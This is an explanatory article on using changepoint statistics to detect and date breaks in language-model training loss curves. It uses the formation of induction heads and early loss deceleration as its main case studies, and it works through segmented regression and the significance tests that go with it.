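# Changepoint analysis of aggregate training loss curves

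## What is a changepoint in a training loss curve?

Changepoint analysis is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting whether and when the process behind a series of measurements changed. The first methods, developed in the 1950s for industrial quality control, located a shift in the mean of independent, otherwise identically distributed measurements (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018, *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*). Researchers have since applied the same idea to speech, finance, genetics and climate records.

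A training loss curve is also a series of measurements, showing how badly a neural network predicts at each step of training. The networks here are mostly language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Their loss falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Sometimes a curve has a step, a bend, or a stretch where it drops faster than expected. Changepoint analysis can test whether such a feature is more than noise and estimate when in training it occurred.

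### Where the numbers come from

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on the token that did come next is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$\ell_i(t) = -\ln p_t(x_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Here t is the training step, and the loss is measured in nats. A token that the model gives probability 0.37 has a loss of 1 nat, and a token it gives probability 0.05 has a loss of 3. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token, which is roughly where an untrained model starts.

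The quantity ℓ_i(t), followed across training for one particular token in its context, is the per-token loss. The aggregate loss is the mean over many tokens:

$$L(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(t)$$

A fall of 0.05 nats in the aggregate loss means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose by about 5%.

Training loss is commonly averaged over one of two sets of tokens. The first is the training batch, the text the network processes at each step and adjusts its parameters to predict better. Kaplan and colleagues' standard batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens in all. Training already computes the batch's average loss, so it is available for every step. The second is a fixed held-out set, text that the researchers keep out of training and run through the model at saved checkpoints. This takes extra computation, so the loss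 is measured less often. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recorded the average training loss every 20 steps, but evaluated their models on 160 million held-out tokens only when a run's total computation crossed one of twelve preset levels.

When training passes over the data only once (a single epoch), every batch is text the model has not seen before. The batch loss is then a noisy measurement of the held-out loss, provided both come from the same kind of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore treat the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss. Porian and colleagues found that their smoothed training loss matched the held-out loss to within roughly the held-out loss's sampling error, which they estimated at 0.001 to 0.002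 nats. Training loss stops being a reliable estimate of held-out loss once data repeats. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models that repeated a smaller set of unique tokens more times had better training loss because they overfitted, so the held-out loss was the more reliable measure.

Training-batch loss and held-out loss have different noise. Each batch is a new sample of text, so an unusually hard batch raises the loss for one step. A fixed held-out set has the same hard passages at every checkpoint, so much of its sampling error shifts the whole curve up or down without adding jitter.

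Smoothing a loss curve removes jitter, but it also blurs sudden changes. Porian and colleagues averaged each point over a window reaching 5% of the step count in either direction, which was sensible for their purpose of comparing models of different sizes. At step 10,000, though, that window runs from step 9,500 to step 10,500, so a sudden drop would appear as a ramp a thousand steps long. Changepoint methods should therefore start from the raw series.

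### Level shifts, kinks, bumps and spikes

The usual way to write such a series is

$$y_t = f(t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where y_t is the logged loss, f(t) is the underlying curve and ε_t is noise. A changepoint is a time at which the statistical model describing the series changes. Usually that means a change in f.

Take an invented run with f(t) = 2 + 20/√t. Suppose that something happens to it at or shortly after step 2,500, and leave out the noise:

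| Loss in nats at step | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2.400 | 2.392 | 2.385 | 2.365 |
| Level shift: 0.05 lower from step 2,501 on | 2.400 | 2.342 | 2.335 | 2.315 |
| Kink: the loss falls half as fast from step 2,500 on | 2.400 | 2.396 | 2.392 | 2.383 |
| Bump: an extra 0.05 of improvement, spread over 200 steps | 2.400 | 2.367 | 2.335 | 2.315 |
| Temporary spike: 0.5 higher from step 2,590 to 2,620 | 2.400 | 2.892 | 2.385 | 2.365 |

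Kinks are harder to date than level shifts. A level shift has its full effect at once, while the effect of a kink builds from zero because the curve stays continuous and only its slope changes. For the kink in the table, the loss differs from what it would have been without the kink by 0.004 nats after 100 steps and 0.017 nats after 500.

"Bump" is a slightly misleading name, since the loss doesn't go up. The term comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), where it means a period when the loss falls visibly faster than before or after. The bump in that paper accompanies the formation of a particular kind of attention head. One can describe a bump as two kinks close together, the first making the curve steeper and the second making it shallower again. If the loss is sampled coarsely enough, a bump looks like a level shift. With a checkpoint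 every 500 steps, the bump and the level shift in the table would give the same numbers, and the spike would not appear.

A spike differs from the others in that the curve returns to its earlier behaviour. *anomaly* (2020), a paper on finding anomalous stretches in time series, uses the term "epidemic changepoint" for a change away from typical behaviour followed by a change back. *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies* (2018) points out that an epidemic change needs only one new set of parameters, whereas two ordinary changepoints need two, because the ordinary model can't represent the third segment as being like the first. Detectors that don't allow for this return handle spikes badly. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) notes that many traditional methods infer additional changepoints just to fit the outliers.

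More generally, the kinds of change a detector can find depend on its cost function, the formula that measures how well a stretch of data fits a single regime. For example, a detector with a cost function chosen to find level shifts will report level shifts. Truong and colleagues therefore include the cost function in their description of a detector.

### Ordinary decay as the null hypothesis

Every changepoint detector compares the data with a model of how the series would look if nothing had changed. In factory monitoring, that model is a constant mean, which doesn't work for a loss curve because loss normally falls during training.

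A test for a constant mean fails badly on the invented run. Nothing happens to the run between steps 1,600 and 6,400, but its average loss falls from 2.387 nats in the first half of that window to 2.279 in the second. If the noise is independent from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.0006, so the difference is nearly 190 standard errors. The test would report a changepoint with overwhelming confidence, then keep splitting each half until it had divided a smooth curve into a series of flat segments.

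A test that allows for a constant slope would still find a changepoint in the same run, because the loss falls by 0.077 nats per thousand steps in the first half of the window and by 0.028 in the second. A healthy loss curve both falls and flattens, so the null hypothesis has to include both.

The standard model of this behaviour is a power law with a floor:

$$L(t) = E + k\,t^{-a}$$

E is the loss that the run approaches but never reaches, k sets the size of the reducible part, and a sets how quickly that part shrinks. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log k − a log t, which is a straight line on log-log axes, so a departure from ordinary decay appears as a deviation from that line.

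Kaplan and colleagues fitted learning curves with a formula of this type, in which the floor depends on the number of parameters. Their fit gives a floor of about 2.38 nats for a model with a billion non-embedding parameters. The part that depends on training time adds 0.31 nats after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000, with steps counted at very large batch size. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and found the same regular decay in its held-out loss.

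Hoffmann and colleagues use E more narrowly, for the entropy of natural text, which is a lower limit on the loss of a model of any size. They add a separate term for the extra loss caused by a model's limited size. Model size is fixed within a run, so the floor of a single curve is the sum of the two.

This baseline is an empirical regularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local model whose slope differs between regimes, and warns against reading it as a universal theorem. Three of its limits matter for changepoint work.

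Kaplan et al. and Wang et al. both find that the loss follows a power law only after an initial transient. This is awkward because the bump that Olsson et al. describe comes early in training, where the power law is weakest as a baseline.

The curve's shape also depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of the parameter adjustments and which engineers usually vary on a schedule. Wang and colleagues held it constant after a warm-up. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) presents a more elaborate formula that takes the schedule as an input. After being fitted to at most three runs, the formula predicts loss curves for schedules it was not fitted to. When the learning rate changes a lot, a formula like this is a fairer null hypothesis.

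The floor is never observed directly, and if an analyst forgets to subtract it, an unbroken power law bends on log-log axes. Without the subtraction, the slope of the invented run goes from −0.17 at step 400 to −0.05 at step 10,000. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss of language models abruptly starts to fall more slowly early in training, which forms a kink on log-log axes. In the paper's 472-million-parameter model, the kink falls at step 4,600 and a loss of 3.16 nats, after which each doubling of the steps lowers the loss by only about 2.4%. The paper's fitted curve includes a floor, but the simpler formula it uses to summarise the kink does not. That formula still typically comes within 1% of the final loss, so a smooth approach to a floor seems to be a plausible alternative description of the later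 part of the curve. The sharpness of the turn would distinguish the two, because a floor produces a gradual bend.

### After the run or during it

An offline analysis starts once the whole loss curve is known, while an online analysis runs during training and decides at every step whether to raise an alarm. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) treats these as the ends of a spectrum based on how many data points after a possible change the method may use.

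Those later points help a great deal. Someone watching the invented run who sees a loss of 2.892 at step 2,600 cannot tell a temporary spike from a permanent rise, but thirty steps later the difference is obvious. The kink is harder to detect because its effect at that point is a fifth of the assumed noise on a single step, so an online detector has to wait for evidence to build up. The online analyst also has less data for fitting the baseline, since the floor is visible mainly in the late part of the curve, which has not been recorded yet. The offline analyst has data on both sides of the suspected change, but learns of it too late to save an extra checkpoint or stop the run.

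### A changed curve and a changed network

Truong and colleagues define changepoint detection as finding changes in the underlying model of a signal. "Model" here means the statistical description of the series, in this case f and the noise, not the neural network. The statement "the curve changed at step 2,500" therefore describes only the recorded loss values. A structural change is a change in how the network computes its predictions, such as the formation of a circuit (a group of components that together carry out some identifiable operation). Establishing that one occurred requires evidence other than the aggregate loss.

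Olsson and colleagues distinguish the bump in the loss curve from a change inside the network. To show that something had formed there, they scored individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In small models they also removed heads and measured what the model could no longer do.

Researchers would like to use the loss curve in place of all that work. They already log the loss, usually every step or every few steps, whereas Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models. More importantly, using the loss requires no prior guess about what will change. The test on repeated random tokens detects a circuit that copies repeated sequences, and researchers could design it because they already knew about that circuit. Abrupt changes that nobody has thought to test for are more worrying,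 and Olsson and colleagues point out that undesired or dangerous behaviour could also emerge abruptly. The loss averages over everything the model predicts, so in principle any change in prediction contributes to it.

Changepoints in the loss curve don't always correspond to changes in what the network has learned. Cutting the learning rate halfway through a run can produce a real changepoint without any new circuit having formed, so a detector can report it correctly without helping us understand the network. A new ability may also affect so few tokens that the average loss barely moves. Olsson and colleagues give the emergence of arithmetic as an example, and expect that it "would be microscopic on the loss curve".

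## What does the loss show when induction heads form?

Induction heads are the best-known case of a new circuit that moves the aggregate loss enough to see. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For any two tokens A and B, the rule is

$$[A][B]\dots[A] \rightarrow [B]$$

Olsson and colleagues give an example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens, the last of which is "leys". Once the name has appeared, a model with induction heads can predict "leys" by looking up what followed the preceding token last time. This works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training, because the model takes the answer from the current text and not from memorised statistics about which words follow which.

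### Why the circuit normally needs two layers

An attention head gives every earlier position a score and copies information from the positions that score highest. The score compares a query computed at the current position with a key computed at the earlier one. In the first layer, the key at a position carries information about the token there but none about its neighbours. This is a problem for induction, because the head has to attend to B on the basis that A came just before it, and the key at B's position contains no information about A.

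A second layer solves this. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies some information about each token into the next position, so B's position carries a record of A. An induction head in the second layer matches the current A to this record, attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. So in practice, one-layer models don't form induction heads, which makes them useful controls.

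### What changed in the window

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. Most were small, with one to six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They ran every saved snapshot on the same 10,000 excerpts of 512 tokens each. Their loss curves average the loss on one fixed token from each excerpt, so they show evaluations at checkpoints, not the training loss at every step.

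Their main measurement is the in-context learning score, which captures how much a model benefits from having more text to look back on:

$$S(t) = L_{50}(t) - L_{500}(t)$$

Here L_50 is the mean loss at the 50th token of an excerpt and L_500 the mean loss at the 500th. Olsson and colleagues also use the opposite sign in places. Early in training the score was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. A score of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Oddly, the final score was about the same for a two-layer model and for the 13-billion-parameter one.

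Induction heads appeared in the same window as the bump in the aggregate loss. In that window, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly from low to high. This score is the fraction of a head's attention, measured on repeated random tokens, that goes to the token the induction rule points to.

For the small models, Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads accounted for the change in predictions. They recorded how the loss on each of the 10,000 tokens changed across the window, then removed heads one at a time. Removing an induction head shifted the per-token losses in roughly the opposite direction, as if undoing part of the change. They did not run this test on the full-scale models, where the evidence is mostly correlational.

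### Models with and without the means to form the heads

The one-layer models had no bump in their loss curves. Their in-context learning scores stayed low, and none of their heads became induction heads. Among the small models, the loss curves of the deeper ones first separated from the one-layer curve at the bump.

This comparison rules out several mundane explanations. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual run of text would have affected the one-layer models too. So would a change in the training schedule, and Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change that explained the window. In the small models, the transition came earlier than the headline figure, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion. But the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no bump, so the warm-up alone can't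 explain it.

Later in training, near 5 billion tokens, a scheduled reduction in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero, slightly bent the small models' loss curves. This deviation appears at exactly the same step for all models, whereas the induction bump is missing in models that can't form induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

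$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns α, and σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is near 0, B's position has A's key, so a head can match A with A and attend to B without another layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models with smeared keys acquired it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. The bump in the loss moved with the induction heads and the in-context learning score. For changepoint work, this is much better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the experimenters moved the supposed cause themselves.

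Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the window is when a model learns to combine its layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. Yet a one-layer smeared-key model goes through the transition with only one attention layer, so it has no others to combine it with. The alternative remains possible in larger models, where other circuits could form at the same time.

### How good is this as changepoint evidence?

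Olsson and colleagues chose the published window from the derivative of the in-context learning score, not by running a changepoint detector on the loss. They then highlighted the window on their plots and pointed out that the loss curve has a bump there. With the window already marked, it is easy to see a bump inside it and overlook small irregularities elsewhere. A blind test would run a detector on the loss curves alone, including those of the one-layer models, and count the changepoints it found inside and outside the window.

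A researcher did find the change by looking at the loss curve, at least by eye and in a small model. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah first noticed the bump in a two-layer model, then looked at which aspects of the per-token loss changed most across it and connected it to in-context learning. We don't know how often investigating a bump of similar size would have turned up nothing.

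The paper's two descriptions of the bump are also a problem, because they overlap but give different dates. Olsson and colleagues call it a stretch of faster improvement, and also the only part of training where the loss curve is not convex, meaning that the curve does not keep flattening. Suppose the loss suddenly starts falling faster at step 2,500 and returns to its earlier rate at step 2,700. The steep stretch lasts 200 steps, but convexity fails only at step 2,500, because the change at step 2,700 makes the curve flatter.

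Convexity also depends on the horizontal axis. A loss that decays exponentially toward a plateau is convex when plotted against tokens, but when plotted against the logarithm of tokens it falls gently, then steeply, then gently again, which looks like a bump. Most of the plots for the full-scale models use a logarithmic axis. The word "only" is also too strong if taken literally, because Olsson and colleagues report an unexplained loss spike in one six-layer model, and a curve that rises and then falls is not convex.

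Time resolution is a bigger limitation for the large models. The small models have a snapshot every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, so around 40 snapshots fall in their transition. The full-scale models have only a few snapshots, at step numbers that double. The four smaller full-scale models have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Their curves are too coarse to show whether a change is a bump or a level shift, or to date either to better than a factor of about two.

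The 34 models are not 34 independent replications. Each was trained once, and many of the runs used the same data in the same order. Retraining some of the small models on a dataset of books produced the same transition, which partly addresses the concern about shared data.

Finally, the average understates how much the predictions changed. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, "Mrs Potter" first appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". The model became worse at predicting "Potter" during the transition because the induction rule predicted "Dursley". Such increases in loss cancel part of the improvement on tokens that do repeat, so the aggregate loss shows only the net effect.

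### When the whole task is induction

The break is much more pronounced when nearly every prediction depends on the circuit. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a synthetic task. Each sequence shows two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a query image from one of the two classes, and the model has to give the matching label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising which label belongs to which character doesn't help.

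The loss first plateaued at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The model had learned to choose one of the two labels in its context but not which one was right, so its accuracy was 50%. When induction heads formed, the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%.

A detector would easily find the drop here, because the loss beforehand is flat, which makes a constant mean a reasonable null hypothesis, and the drop removes almost all the remaining loss. In ordinary pretraining, the same kind of circuit lowers the loss on some tokens, while the loss on the others keeps falling for unrelated reasons.

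The loss can drop suddenly even if the network changes gradually. Singh and colleagues held selected activations at chosen values throughout training, a technique they call clamping, to see how the rest of the circuit learned. They identified three subcircuits that develop smoothly and whose interaction may produce the drop. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had tended to treat as easy. On this account, the changepoint in the loss marks when the subcircuits together become good enough to use, and they may have been developing for some time before then.

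Other studies are consistent with this. Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences whose transition probabilities the models had to infer from context. The loss dropped for a second time as the induction head formed, but the positional embeddings (the parameters that represent a token's position in the sequence) had started to change shortly before. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) finds that a small language model forms previous-token heads in one stage and induction heads in the next. It identifies these stages by measuring the geometry of the loss around the current parameters, not from the loss curve.

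Synthetic tasks make the causal link easier to establish. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a transformer to 19 pseudo-parameters, three of which together perform induction. The growth of those three drives the fall in the loss, and the induction head emerges without the other 16. No one has explained the bump in a large language model's loss in comparable detail, because many other things improve at the same time.

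### Predicting when the heads appear

If researchers could predict the date of the transition, a detector would only have to search a short part of the curve. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for such a prediction. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size and the context size (the number of tokens per sequence). They added six models from Pythia, a public family with many saved checkpoints, and fitted a formula to 35 models in all:

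$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

U is the number of training steps before induction heads emerge, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the context size. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to nearly 7 billion parameters. Doubling the batch size makes the heads emerge after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens, because each step uses twice as many tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens.

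Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy. Converting steps to tokens multiplies both the prediction and the observation by B × C, which ranges over several orders of magnitude in these runs and would create a high correlation almost by itself. The formula still did well in cross-validation on the number of steps, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variance in models left out of the fit.

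The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' small models. These were trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens with about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch size of around 128. The formula then predicts a transition at 0.37 billion tokens, well before the observed 1 to 3 billion. These sequences are four times as long as the longest used to fit the formula, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay induction heads by making the right token harder to find. The long warm-up in Olsson and colleagues' runs may also have contributed to the delay. The formula's predictions are therefore most useful for runs similar to those used to fit it.

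Aoyama and colleagues dated each transition by applying a changepoint method to the prefix-matching score rather than the loss. They fitted three straight segments to the score's curve, for a flat start, a rapid rise and a plateau, and took the join between the first two as the date of emergence. So the formula predicts when heads begin to show the prefix-matching attention pattern. The share of repeated tokens that the model ranked first rose slightly later, and a bump in the loss might lag similarly.

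### How large is the bump?

Measurements of the bump's size in real pretraining are hard to find. Olsson and colleagues plot the bump and call it small, but don't give its size in nats. Aoyama and colleagues report their models' final validation loss, but not the shape of the loss curve around the time induction heads form.

The in-context learning score allows a rough estimate. Before the transition, the loss largely stopped improving beyond the 50th token of an excerpt, and afterwards it continued to improve. Suppose the new heads give no benefit up to token 50, and that the benefit then grows with the logarithm of position until it reaches 0.25 nats at token 500, the smallest rise consistent with the reported scores. The average benefit over a 512-token excerpt is

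$$\frac{1}{512}\int_{50}^{512} 0.25\,\frac{\ln(i/50)}{\ln 10}\,di \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

In the small models, this would have accumulated over roughly 2,000 steps. The estimate assumes that the whole rise in the score came from better predictions late in the excerpt, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

The bump also need not be the same size in every run. Aoyama and colleagues counted how often a pair of tokens repeats within a sequence, which indicates how many predictions the induction rule could get right. In 1,024-token sequences from CC-100, the web text they trained on, about 6% of tokens complete a repeated pair. In the Pile, a more mixed collection of text, the figure is about 36%. Many of these tokens would be easy to predict anyway, but a sixfold difference should still affect the size of the bump. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the proportion of sequences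 containing repeated pairs, the heads grew more slowly and ended up weaker, but the time at which they emerged did not change significantly. Two runs could therefore have bumps at the same step but of quite different sizes.

Public checkpoints often begin too late to show whether induction heads caused the bump in the loss. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares when circuits form in three model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. The earliest available checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE, and induction heads may well have formed by then. A log of the training loss at every step could still contain the bump for runs like these, but no one could confirm its cause without earlier checkpoints.

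## How does segmented regression find and date a single break?

Segmented regression fits straight lines that join at an unknown point and estimates where they join. With one join, the model is

$$y = a + b\,x + d\,(x-c)_+ + \varepsilon$$

where (x − c)_+ equals x − c when x is above c, and zero otherwise. The slope is b up to c and b + d after it. The two lines meet at c, so the model describes a kink. Aoyama and colleagues used a version with two joins to date the emergence of induction heads. For a loss curve, x and y are usually the logarithms of the step and the loss, because an ordinary power law is then a single straight line once the floor is subtracted.

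### Searching for the join

For any fixed c, this is ordinary linear regression. The simplest way to find c is therefore to try many values, fit a, b and d by least squares for each one, and keep the c that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals.

Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, uses this method on 218 years of American data to ask whether economic growth slows once government debt passes some level. He tried 601 debt levels between 10% and 70% of GDP, and the best fit had its kink at 43.8%. A search like this has to exclude break points near the extremes of the data, because a segment with only a few points can fit their noise.

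Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, lists two drawbacks of grid search. It becomes slow when there are several joins or a lot of data, and it treats the chosen c as if it had been known all along, which can make the standard errors of the slopes too small. His alternative starts from a guess c̃ and improves it. Moving the join slightly to the right lowers the term (x − c)_+ by the same small amount at every point beyond the join, so near the guess

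$$d\,(x-c)_+ \approx d\,(x-\tilde c)_+ - d\,(c-\tilde c)\,I(x>\tilde c)$$

where I(x > c̃) is 1 beyond the guess and 0 before it. The right-hand side is linear in two unknown coefficients, d and g = d(c − c̃). An ordinary regression estimates both, and the new guess is c̃ + g/d. The coefficient g is the gap between the two fitted lines at the current guess. When the guess is right the lines meet, g is close to zero, and the procedure stops.

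Suppose the guess for a loss curve is a log step of 8.0, which is step 2,981, and the regression gives d = 0.20 and g = 0.10. The next guess is 8.0 + 0.10/0.20 = 8.5, or step 4,915. In Muggeo's example of Down syndrome births by mother's age, the method moved from a guess of 25 years to 31.1 in five rounds. It can settle on a join that is only locally best, so he recommends running it from several starting points. A grid search for one break in one loss curve takes so little compute that it is worth running, at least as a check.

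### Why an ordinary F-test fails

Both methods return a value of c even if the data have no kink. To test whether the kink is real, the natural statistic compares the residual variance of a straight line with that of the best bent line:

$$T = n\,\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{straight}} - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{bent}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{bent}}}$$

The analyst chose c to make T as large as possible, so the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84 does not apply. That cutoff comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which T would follow in large samples if the analyst had fixed c in advance. When d = 0 there is no join, every c describes the same straight line, and the search finds the place where the noise looks most like a bend.

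Statisticians call c a nuisance parameter that is present only under the alternative. In *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, Andrews and Ploberger (1994) point out that the classical optimality results for the likelihood-ratio, Wald and Lagrange multiplier tests don't apply here, and they give the unknown changepoint as an example.

The correction for searching over dates is large. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives critical values for the largest statistic over all dates in the middle 70% of a series. For a shift in one coefficient, the 5% value is 8.68, which would have a p-value of 0.003 in the ordinary chi-squared table. Andrews' values are for coefficients that jump at the break. A kink needs a somewhat smaller correction because moving the join slightly changes the fit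 only slightly, but Muggeo reports that classical tests for a kink still reject about three to five times too often.

One remedy is an upper bound on the p-value due to the statistician Robert Davies. The analyst picks between five and ten candidate joins and computes at each the ratio S of the estimated d to its standard error. If M is the largest absolute value of S, and V is the sum of the absolute changes in S from each candidate to the next, the two-sided bound is

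$$p \lesssim 2\left[\Phi(-M) + \frac{V e^{-M^2/2}}{\sqrt{8\pi}}\right]$$

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the first term is the ordinary p-value and the second corrects for searching over candidate breaks. Suppose S rises from 0.5 at the first candidate to 2.5 and falls back to 1.0 by the last. Then V = 3.5, and an ordinary p-value of 0.012 becomes 0.074. The correction grows with V because a statistic that swings up and down as c moves has more independent chances to be large. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended his results to linear models with an unknown noise variance, which is usually the case for a loss curve.

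The null distribution for a kink depends on the data, so no table can cover it, and Hansen simulates it instead. His procedure fits the straight line and multiplies each residual by an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, which creates an artificial data set with realistic noise and no kink. It then fits both models to this data set, including the whole search over c, and records T. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the T from the real data.

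T was 5.66 for the growth data. The chi-squared table with one degree of freedom would give p = 0.017, and counting c as a second free parameter would give 0.059. The simulated p-value was 0.15. There may still be a kink, because in Hansen's simulations the test detected a kink of about the estimated size only 72% of the time.

The test simulates noise with independent random multipliers, so the simulated noise is uncorrelated between neighbouring points, but neighbouring points on a smoothed loss curve are correlated because they average many of the same steps. The test also uses a straight line as its null hypothesis, so with enough data it will reject that line in favour of a kink for any smoothly bending curve.

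### How precisely can a kink be dated?

If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ, and the join lies in the middle of n evenly spaced points, the standard error of the estimated join is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat c) \approx \frac{4\sigma}{|d|\sqrt{n}}$$

In the invented run from the first section, the slope changes by 0.00004 nats per step at the kink at step 2,500. With noise of 0.02 nats and a window of 500 steps on either side, the standard error of the kink's estimated date is about 63 steps, so a 95% interval would be roughly 250 steps wide. With the same noise, segmented regression could usually date a level shift of 0.05 nats to within a step or two.

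Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the loss curve is straight on either side of the break. In the invented run, ordinary flattening alone changes the slope by 0.00005 nats per step between steps 2,000 and 3,000, more than the kink does.

More data also helps less in locating a kink than in locating a jump. Hansen notes that the error in a kink's position shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, whereas the error in a jump's position shrinks in proportion to the number of observations. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data for a kink and twice the data for a jump. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019) covers the case where the analyst doesn't know which to expect. If the fitted model allows a jump but the true break is a kink, the error shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times the data.

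The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is unreliable in moderate samples. In Hansen's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true join 90% of the time did so only 67% to 75% of the time. He recommends keeping every value of c that a test doesn't reject, with the test's cutoff set by simulation, which raised coverage to between 87% and 91%. For the growth data this interval runs from 31% to 70%, and 70% is the highest value he searched.

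### Loss deceleration in language models

Mircea and colleagues applied the same idea to the early kink in language models' loss curves, which they call "loss deceleration". Their formula comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a curve made of power-law segments with smooth joins. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes the general version as n + 1 segments for n breaks. With one break it can be written as

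$$L(t) - E = k\,t^{-s}\left(1+(t/t_d)^{1/f}\right)^{-\Delta f}$$

The parameters are:

- E, the floor.
- k, the loss above the floor that the first segment would have at step 1.
- s, the rate of improvement in the first segment, which is its downward slope on log-log axes.
- Δ, the change in that rate at the break, which is negative for a slowdown.
- t_d, the step at which the two segments would cross.
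- f, the smoothness of the join, where values near zero give a sharp corner.

As f goes to zero, the logarithm of the right-hand side approaches log k − s log t − Δ(log t − log t_d)_+. This is the bent segmented-regression line from the start of this section, with x = log t.

The team trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps, with about half a million tokens per batch. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then stayed constant. The team also analysed the loss curves of two larger public models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The batch losses were too noisy for a stable fit, so the team replaced the loss at step t with the average loss from step t/1.2 to step t. This averaging window grows with t and is 1,000 steps long at step 6,000. They then fitted the logarithm of the smoothed loss at points evenly spaced in log t.

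The last column of this table, calculated from the fitted smoothness, gives the range of steps over which the middle 80% of the change in slope occurs.

| Model | Break step | Loss at break (nats) | Later rate | Smoothness f | Middle 80% of the change (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 3,800–9,200 |
| 37M | 5,900 | 3.60 | 0.016 | 0.24 | 3,500–10,000 |
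| 78M | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 0.29 | 3,100–11,200 |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 0.34 | 2,800–12,700 |
| 285M | 5,300 | 3.14 | 0.025 | 0.44 | 2,000–13,900 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 0.39 | 2,000–10,800 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 0.76 | 700–19,700 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 0.76 | 900–24,400 |

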